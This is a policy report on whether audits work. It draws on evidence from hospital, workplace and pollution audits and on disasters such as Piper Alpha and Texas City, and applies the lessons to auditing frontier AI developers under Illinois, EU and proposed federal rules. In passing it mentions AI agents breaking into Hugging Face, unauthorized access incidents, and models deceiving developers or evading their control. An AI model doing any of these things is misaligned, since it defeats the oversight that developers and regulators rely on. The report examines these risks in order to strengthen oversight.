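Hospital accreditors examine how a hospital organizes its work and, in many programs, how staff treat patients. Researchers can compare the results with patient deaths, which are harder to hide than minor injuries. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found that accreditation did harm overall. The results for deaths were mixed.

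*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* analyzes 13,062 yearly records from the country's public hospitals and concludes that accreditation didn't improve quality. Simple comparisons of mortality rates can mislead. The general mortality rate at hospitals that gained accreditation fell from 12.0 to 10.5, which suggests that accreditation helped, but the rate at unaccredited hospitals was only 8.0, which suggests that it did harm.

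Selection can make accredited organizations look worse as well as better. In Indonesia, mortality was slightly but not significantly higher at accredited hospitals. *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* suggests this is because most referral hospitals, which take the sickest patients, are accredited.

The more favorable results have weaknesses too. In South Korea, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell after hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. That study compares the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so better treatment everywhere could explain some of the fall. Danish researchers adjusted for differences between patients and still found lower 30-day mortality at hospitals that complied more fully with the accreditation standards. However,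 well-run hospitals may both comply more fully and save more patients, without compliance causing the lower mortality. The researchers also found no difference in how many patients had to return urgently, as *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* notes.

### Inspections of the workplace

Government safety inspectors check machines, scaffolding and chemicals, and can order changes or impose fines. This is different from assessing whether a company has a sound management system. The evidence for inspections is stronger because California chose some of its inspections at random.

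Selecting workplaces for inspection at random matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anybody inspects it, and a careless study would credit the inspection for the improvement. Carefully matching inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones may not fix this, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that the results of such comparisons can be highly inaccurate.

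*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. Costs fell more than the number of injuries, which suggests that the inspections prevented serious injuries as well as minor ones. The researchers found no harm to sales, wages or employment.

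Other studies differ a lot on the size of the effect. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier results and estimated a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 percent. Many of the underlying studies weren't randomized. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, another systematic review, describes the effects of enforcement as more consistent but smaller than those of other measures.

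McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues mostly found that inspections in Alberta had no effect on injury claims. Claims fell by 28 percent in the second year at transport firms with more than one inspection, but rose by 12 percent in the first year at inspected construction firms. Inspectors may have picked construction sites that were already becoming more dangerous, or workers may have filed more claims after a visit. The inspections themselves are unlikely to have made the sites more dangerous.

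### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most informative experiment for the design of AI audits took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

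These safeguards didn't work. Some auditors sold reports for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements without warning. The technicians found 56 percent of readings met the legal limit. Auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often, and a suspicious number of their readings were just under the limit.

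Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly chose half for a different system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for honest work.
- Technicians repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

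The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 16 to 31). Better auditors can't explain the change, because the same audit firms reported more honestly at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41).

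The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because factories got all four together. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have done much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately.

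Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and the share of readings that met the limit barely changed. Better audits gave the regulator better information, but factories cut pollution mainly where that information was likely to lead to a penalty.

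### What common injuries say about disasters

Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. A refinery can reduce its injury rate by making everyone wear gloves and hold the handrail, but these measures won't stop a tank from overflowing. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, warns in *Measuring Health & Safety Performance* against treating a low rate of injuries that keep people off work as proof of good overall safety. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

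Injury rates may still have some use. A company that investigates every small accident properly gets practice that could help with a large one, and a rising injury rate can be a sign that maintenance or training is getting worse. But there is little direct evidence that the risks of small and large accidents rise and fall together. Audit scores can also be a poor guide to accident risk. Budworth (2013), in *Performance indicators*, mentions a study of South African mines that had good safety-audit scores and poor accident records.

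*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety at 211 certified American manufacturers improved more after certification where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. This is somewhat encouraging because theorists of industrial disasters regard such operations as the most prone to catastrophe. However, these companies also chose to get certified, and better safety performance in a manufacturer's ordinary records doesn't show that a disaster has become less likely.

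Airline data come closer to measuring the accidents people most want to prevent. IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires its members to pass IOSA, an audit of how an airline manages and controls its operations. IATA's figures usually show fewer accidents per flight among audited airlines. But airlines outside the program are more likely to be small or to fly in countries with weak regulators, so the comparison shows that passing the audit predicts safety, but not whether the audit improves it.

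The main obstacle to better evidence is that disasters are rare. Even for ordinary injuries, the Institute for Work & Health notes that many workplaces have too few to tell a trend from chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of statistical significance, with equal groups, researchers need roughly

*d* = 7.85 × (1 + 1/*r*) / (ln *r*)²

disasters among the uncertified sites, where *r* is the risk at certified sites divided by the risk at uncertified ones. If certification reduces the risk by 20 percent, *r* is 0.8 and *d* is about 355. Suppose one uncertified site in 1,000 has a disaster each year. Researchers would have to follow 10,000 sites of each kind for more than 35 years. Even if certification halved the risk, they would need about 49 disasters among the uncertified sites, or nearly five years of data on the same 20,000 sites.

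### How far the results apply to AI developers

There are too few frontier developers to do a study like these on AI catastrophes. If five audited developers went ten years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on each one's yearly risk would still be about 6 percent, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of release decisions. Researchers could compare more common failures, such as lapses in monitoring, but six companies would be too few even for that. If three of the six were randomly chosen for audits, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three did better than all of the others even if the audits had no effect.

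The certification studies apply only partly to AI. The selection effect probably does apply, because a developer that volunteers for a demanding audit is likely to be more careful than one that refuses. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a voluntary audit even if it changes nothing. The benefits of certification itself are less certain. Factories learn from injuries that happen every month, while a developer may get no warning before the first catastrophe. The improvements also took time. Among the first firms to join Ontario's program, the reduction was 5 percent in the first year, too small to distinguish from chance, and 15 percent in the fourth. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect in six months of 2026, so a management system there may not stay the same long enough to have a comparable effect.

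Reporting could distort results for AI developers in the opposite direction from Alberta's. An audited company might search its records more thoroughly and find more incidents, as Anthropic did when staff gathering material for METR came across a fourth case of unauthorized access. Comparing incident counts would then make it look as if the audit had made the company less safe. Researchers would do better to count failures that an outsider can check, such as days when a safeguard wasn't running.

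California's inspections are a good precedent for checks with a clear standard, such as whether an intruder could reach the servers that hold a model's weights. An inspector who finds an unlocked door can order the company to lock it. Nobody has an equally clear standard for whether a model would undermine human control, so the result from California is weak evidence about examiners who would have to judge that.

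Of Gujarat's lessons, the one about incentives probably applies best to AI developers, and it supports having a regulator assign their auditors and collect the fees. The regulator could also send a second team to repeat part of each audit, for instance by retracing one release decision in five. But Gujarat's auditors were measuring pollution against a numerical limit, so a second reading could expose a false one, whereas two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are "sufficient". With so few qualified auditors, the second team might also be former colleagues of the first. The experience of factories slightly over the limit suggests that honest auditing alone won't change much if nothing happens to developers with bad reports.

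None of these studies isolates the part of a governance audit that concerns executives and directors. ISO has begun work on a workplace safety standard for leadership and governance. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reports that the committee writing the standard had identified a gap in its knowledge of how leadership and governance affect safety.

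Developers could start to fill that gap by running trials within one company. For example, a developer that grants 800 filter exemptions a year through 40 teams could audit 20 randomly chosen teams this year and the rest next year. At the end of the first year, it could compare how many exemptions took effect without approval between the two groups. Such a trial could show within a year whether audits change what staff do, but it couldn't measure the effect on catastrophic risk.

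## Why some organizations passed audits and then had disasters

Disasters are too rare to study the way researchers have studied workplace injuries, but official inquiries have examined individual disasters in detail. Inquiries into an oil platform fire, a refinery explosion and the loss of a military aircraft all found that somebody had audited or formally assessed the safety arrangements that failed. The organizations had usually "passed" only in the sense that operations continued afterward. Some auditors missed the problem, while others reported it but managers didn't fix it.

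### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform operated by Occidental Petroleum in the North Sea. The platform's permit-to-work system required workers to get a signed form before repairing equipment, so that others would know not to use it. That day, workers had removed a safety valve from a spare pump. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* explains that the permits for the pump and the valve didn't refer to each other and were probably in different offices. When the main pump failed that night, the control room staff knew only about the pump permit. They restarted the spare, and fuel leaked from where the valve had been.

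Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, said that workers had "habitually and frequently departed from" the permit system, as Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports. Occidental audited safety regularly, but the inquiry found the audits ineffective, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The company heard of no problems with permits and concluded that the system was working, according to an account of the inquiry's findings in the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). This helps to explain why the audits were ineffective, because people rarely report a shortcut that everyone takes.

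The paperwork could also look normal when there were problems in the permit process. Steve Rae, a survivor, described going to the control room to get a permit signed and finding nobody there. He would wait for an operator to come back instead of raising the problem (National Academies). An auditor who read his permit afterward would have seen a valid signature.

Managers had been slow to act on earlier warnings. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger died after the night shift improvised a lifting job without the extra permit it needed. The company investigated, but its report didn't cover how well one shift briefed the next, and The Chemical Engineer reports that the resulting changes had no lasting effect. Tests three years before the disaster had found blockages in 40 to 50 percent of the nozzles in the firefighting system, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Other reports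 had warned that a large fire would be "almost impossible to fight", but managers rejected fireproofing and undersea shutoff valves as impractical (The Press and Journal).

An auditor at an AI developer could avoid Occidental's mistake by watching staff handle live alerts about AI agents, as well as reading the procedure for handling them.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. Under British regulations of 1992, each offshore operator had to submit a safety case, a written argument with evidence that it had its major hazards under control, and show that it had adequate arrangements for audits. No British offshore platform has had a disaster on the same scale since then, but the regulator, the equipment and the evacuation plans all changed too, so better auditing may have contributed little to this record. In an inspection program that ended in 2007, the British regulator still found widespread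 problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment offshore.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

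Auditors from other BP sites had spent a week at the refinery in 2001 and another in 2004 to audit process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks rather than falls and cuts. In 2001 they found that operating procedures were out of date and that staff still hadn't carried out safety recommendations from 1993. In 2004 they found that 20 percent of open safety actions were overdue. The CSB concluded that BP's auditors had identified many of the weaknesses that later contributed to the explosion.

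At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) compared successive audits and found the same problems recurring, especially overdue inspections and tests.

| Refinery | Overdue at one audit | Overdue at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 650 relief valves and 62 pressure vessels (2002) | 134 relief valves and 166 pressure vessels (2005) |
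| Toledo | 44 safety valves (2001) | 54 safety valves and 77 protection monitors (2004) |
| Whiting | More than 10% of relief valves (2001) | 100 relief valves and 534 alarm components (2003) |
| Texas City | A "large number" of relief systems, alarms, vessels and tanks (2001) | An unstated number of relief valves, vessels, tanks and critical instruments (2004) |

Carson had clearly made progress on its relief valves. But the panel thought BP tended to clear a backlog without fixing the cause, so the backlog grew again.

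Staff also closed findings before anyone had solved the problem. In 2002, auditors found that staff at the Cherry Point refinery hadn't tested the fire water system in two units. The refinery marked the finding as closed. Three years later, auditors found that staff still hadn't tested the system, and wrote that they had closed the finding with "intent of compliance—not actual compliance". The Carson refinery closed some findings once it had a plan to deal with them. The CSB found that maintenance staff at Texas City could close a job order before anybody had done the work. Nobody from outside a refinery checked its closed findings until the next audit, usually three years later.

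At an AI developer, an auditor could choose ten findings that the company closed last year and try to reproduce each fault.

BP's auditors spent 60 to 70 percent of their time in the field, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, which also found that BP often corrected problems promptly. But the auditors had only a week, which is very little time for a large refinery, and they concentrated on whether BP had the management systems that the law required. The panel found little sign that they checked whether those systems were making the refineries safer.

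BP also judged process safety mainly by injury rates. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the Texas City bonus plan, and it determined 10 percent of the bonus, compared with 50 percent for cost measures. In 2004 workers recorded 48,000 observations in a program about safe behavior that seldom covered process safety. The panel concluded that improving injury rates had given BP false confidence.

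An AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence about whether an AI agent could sabotage the company's research. For each catastrophic risk, an auditor could ask which figure in the board's papers would get worse if the danger grew.

Reports of problems also lost detail as they moved up the organization. BP combined the refineries' figures before they reached the head of refining and marketing, so nobody at that level could see from the formal reports which refinery was doing badly. After an audit, the head apparently heard either that a site was in compliance or that certain things needed attention. The vice president responsible for safety and technology in refining didn't receive the audit reports on the five refineries.

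An auditor could check for this at an AI developer by comparing the original wording of one serious finding with every later summary, up to the version the directors read.

But some of the bad news did reach BP's senior management. A 2003 audit described the refinery's infrastructure as being in poor condition and criticized a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had instead of seeking enough to deal with the risks. BP's response relied on measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year later. In 2004, executives challenged their refineries to cut another 25 percent from their 2005 budgets. The CSB's chairman, Merritt (2007), testified to Congress that at least one member of BP's executive board had by then seen audit evidence of the harm from underinvestment. Clearer reporting wouldn't have been enough unless BP was also willing to spend money.

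After the explosion, BP moved its auditors out of the refining business and planned to recruit about half of them from outside the company. It doubled fieldwork to ten days. The new team would verify that refineries had fixed each problem and report overdue work as high as the group chief executive. The Baker panel thought these changes would greatly improve the audits if BP kept them up.

The early evidence was discouraging. In October 2009 federal workplace regulators proposed fines of $87 million, mostly because BP hadn't corrected hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP contested the fines, but agreed the next year to pay $50.6 million to settle the part of the case about those uncorrected hazards. According to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025), the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations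 on Texas City by 2025, but closing a recommendation doesn't show that it prevented accidents. The evidence is better for moving people away from danger than for the new audits. An explosion at a Wisconsin refinery in 2018 killed nobody. The operator had already moved contractors' trailers off the site and begun to require blast-resistant ones during major maintenance (CSB).

### The Nimrod

Safety cases spread beyond oil platforms, and in September 2002 Britain made them compulsory for military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case that was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

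The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The process took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

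BAE had left the hazard that later destroyed XV230 marked "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had resolved it or rated its severity. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review found that BAE misled the ministry and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004 about how much work remained. But neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked many hard questions. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the ministry as accepting the document with little review or challenge.

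Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* explains that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork for a conclusion they had already reached, much as Power's theory of audit as ritual would predict. The London Review of Books compares the safety case to the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The plan gave physically impossible cooling times for meat, and inspectors didn't notice.

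The ministry had also dismissed an earlier warning from a team examining the Nimrod fleet, which reported in 1998 that staff numbers and experience were falling and that managers would need to watch closely for threats to safety. Notes of a meeting that September describe such concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, says that full airworthiness audits lapsed during the years of budget cuts and reorganization that followed.

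Before relying on a developer's risk report, an auditor could list every risk that was still unresolved or unrated when the company approved a release, and ask who had accepted each one.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness and a new structure of duty holders, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). He also wanted safety cases to be shorter and the ministry to produce them itself (Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*). There appears to be no published study of whether these changes reduced accidents. The Royal Air Force retired XV230's model in March 2010, so nobody can compare its record before and after the reforms.

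### What corrective actions change

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae studied safety audit reports rather than disasters, and sorted the findings and corrective actions by what they addressed. Auditors mostly asked for changes to documents and administrative systems, and seldom for changes to a physical hazard. An organization could therefore complete every corrective action and leave workers in nearly as much danger as before.

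Changing a document can sometimes matter, though. At Texas City, technicians had no written procedure for calibrating the gauge on the tower, and its data sheet was out of date. The CSB thought this had probably caused the false reading. Updating the data sheet would count as paperwork, but it might have helped prevent the explosion.

An auditor at an AI developer could similarly sort last year's corrective actions into those that changed how a model or safeguard worked and those that changed only a document. For each document change, the auditor would then check whether anyone had worked differently because of it.

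### The cases that inquiries don't see

Inquiries are held after disasters, so they can show how an audit failed but not how often audits fail. Investigators also know which of the auditors' findings turned out to matter, while the auditors had to pick those findings out of a long list without knowing what would happen.

An inquiry into one explosion can't show how common long-overdue audit findings are at plants that haven't had disasters, and that figure is needed to judge how well such findings predict disasters. Suppose nine out of ten plants that had disasters had overdue findings. If only two out of ten other plants had them, they would be a powerful warning, because the odds of a disaster would be 36 times as high at plants with overdue findings as at plants without them. If eight out of ten other plants had them, the odds would be only 2.25 times as high. If nine out of ten did, overdue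 findings would not help predict disasters.

The Baker panel examined BP's other four refineries as well as Texas City, which gave it a better basis for comparison than most investigations have. It found serious process safety weaknesses at all five, including a tolerance of dangerous departures from normal practice. Only Texas City had suffered a disaster as large as the explosion, so these weaknesses can't fully explain why it happened there. The panel also suspected that other companies had similar problems.

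Disasters that audits prevent are even harder to count, because there is no explosion to investigate. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found an imminent hazard at BP's Whiting refinery. Pressure had built up between some relief valves and the rupture disks beneath them, thin plates designed to burst before the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous. Pressure trapped above a disk can stop it from bursting when it should. The consultants told BP immediately, and BP warned its other refineries. The visit may have prevented an explosion, but nobody can know. The warning didn't fix the problem everywhere. In June the consultants found that BP had missed a chance to correct a related fault at Texas City, and in November state inspectors reported further problems with rupture disks at Whiting.

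## What laws and agreements require of outside reviewers

American law required BP to audit process safety at its refineries at least every three years, but BP could use its own employees and keep the results private. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor and publish the report with redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the law very similar to California's and New York's except for the audit, which no other state requires.

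### What an Illinois audit covers

The law's audit requirement applies to any "large frontier developer". The Illinois General Assembly's text defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup with billions in funding but little revenue would be exempt, however powerful its model. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

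The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the law, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

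Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An auditor therefore has to compare what the developer tells the public with what it knows. METR found a gap between the two in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. An Illinois auditor who found a similar gap would have to decide whether the gap was big enough to mislead.

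The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits what the auditor has to examine. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
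- evaded the control of its developer or user

The invented register entry discussed earlier describes a criminal group using a model to shut down a power grid in winter. If the criminals directed the attack themselves, the definition probably wouldn't cover it, even if thousands of people died. A developer could then leave that risk out of its framework, and an Illinois auditor would have no violation to report.

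The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section of the law, so the audit doesn't directly cover it. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't have qualified, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

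### Conformity or adequacy?

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 and explain any material deviations. The law defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Few auditors would call Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of tests in 2024 material. The invented June release is harder to judge, because the company followed most of its rules but let the public use a model for two days after its biology safeguard failed a test. An auditor could reasonably report substantial compliance with one material deviation, and a reader who saw only a short summary might conclude that the company had passed.

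The audit mainly tests compliance. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but section 10 doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A developer could comply by publishing a very permissive threshold and following it. Even the auditor's recommendations are supposed to improve compliance, not make the framework stricter.

However, the report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its obligations. This requirement comes closest to a full governance audit. To judge whether a head of safety is empowered, an auditor has to find out whether executives have overruled that person, and why. A good auditor could use this clause to test how controls are designed and whether they worked over the year. But the law doesn't require the auditor to trace a particular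 release or read board papers, so a less ambitious auditor could describe only the organization chart.

### Who may do the audit

Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Financial auditors have a settled body of rules with almost the same name, but AI auditors have no equivalent, and Illinois neither names a standard nor licenses AI auditors. An accounting firm that had hired a few specialists could probably meet these requirements, as could an evaluation firm that had learned to audit.

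The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client or require a waiting period for people who move between the two companies. It also doesn't explicitly ban the auditor from selling advice to the developer, though the rules for ISO certifiers prohibit this.

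Gujarat's old pollution audit system had safeguards that Illinois lacks, including a limit on how long an auditor could keep the same client, but many auditors still reported false readings. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. These requirements may make some auditors more careful, but they are a weak substitute for taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

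### What the auditor can see and the public can read

The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. "Materials" should include board papers and chat records if the auditor needs them. The word less clearly includes interviews or a demonstration of a live system, so a developer might hand over documents but refuse to make its engineers available. The auditor could reply that accepted auditing practice calls for interviews, but writing them into the contract would be safer.

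The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and the copying, removal or keeping of materials. The law lists legitimate purposes for these restrictions, such as protecting trade secrets, but doesn't require them to be proportionate. In an extreme case, the auditor might have to write the detailed assessment of controls largely from memory. An auditor who couldn't keep any evidence would also struggle to meet normal auditing standards, as the same law requires.

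Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

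The law doesn't require any outsider to check whether the redactions were necessary. If state officials ask for the report, the developer can give them a redacted version too. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone except the developer and its auditor will read the whole report. The developer does have to keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

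There is no deadline for finishing the audit either. The developer must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, but the 30-day deadline to publish starts only when it receives the report. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Penalties in Illinois

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur these penalties by failing to have an audit done or by breaking its own framework, so an audit report that describes a material deviation could become evidence against the company. The law does not penalize auditors for careless work.

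A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Publication may be a stronger incentive, particularly for a company such as Anthropic that has filed to go public. But fining developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for allowing nine days of outside testing if it committed to 14, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

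### California and New York

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds "no analog in California or New York law" for the Illinois audit. New York's amended RAISE Act therefore doesn't require one. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

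SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also disclose, with each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet both requirements by writing that it consults outsiders when it considers this useful, and then disclosing that it consulted none.

Still, SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a developer commits to an annual outside review in the framework it publishes under the law, skipping the review violates the law. The developer can avoid this by making the promise outside that framework. OpenAI, for instance, has two frameworks, so an auditor would need to check which commitments appear in the one it publishes under SB 53.

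Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have effectively created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. For audits, the Illinois law alone would have this effect, because a developer that has to show an Illinois auditor how it governs its models will mostly be describing decisions it made outside Illinois.

Other state bills concern the supply and conduct of auditors. California's SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct. Virginia's HB 797 is also meant to develop the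 auditing profession. A register could be useful in Illinois, where developers must judge for themselves whether an auditor is competent, but registration alone wouldn't show that an auditor could assess a frontier developer.

### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require an external governance audit. A company that signs its safety chapter must make its board or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing risk, and assign other people to manage risks, monitor them and check that the process works. Internal auditors can do the checking, with outside assurance "as appropriate".

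At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, and send the assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. Illinois requires an outside review, mainly of compliance. The European approach covers adequacy, which is the more important question, but the company makes the first assessment itself.

The Code is stricter about outside testing of models. Signatories normally have to let qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, the EU's term for the most serious dangers of general-purpose AI. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. The second exception makes sense because evaluators are scarce, but a company might also find nobody because it offered poor terms. The AI Office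 would need to see those terms to tell which reason applied.

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

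Because the AI Office can appoint the experts, a developer can't always choose its own reviewer. This addresses the problem that Gujarat solved by assigning auditors. Under the Act, however, those experts evaluate a model rather than audit the whole company. To learn whether directors saw a test result before a release, the AI Office would probably have to use its power to demand documents.

### The FRONTIER Act

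A bill before the US Congress would require both a compliance audit and an adequacy review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The table compares the sponsors' text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with the Illinois law. All three reviews apply only to companies with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

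| Question | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal review of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| What is the main question? | Did the developer substantially comply with section 10, including its own framework? | Did it substantially comply with its own framework? | Do its framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
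| Who reviews? | Any competent, independent third party | Any competent, independent third party | An organization with a federal license |
| What can the reviewer use? | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| How often? | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

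The federal bill's compliance audit provision copies much of the Illinois wording but explicitly gives auditors access to staff. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers couldn't write all of the criteria themselves. The bill would also cover help with cyber weapons, so the power grid scenario that Illinois probably excludes would be much more likely to count.

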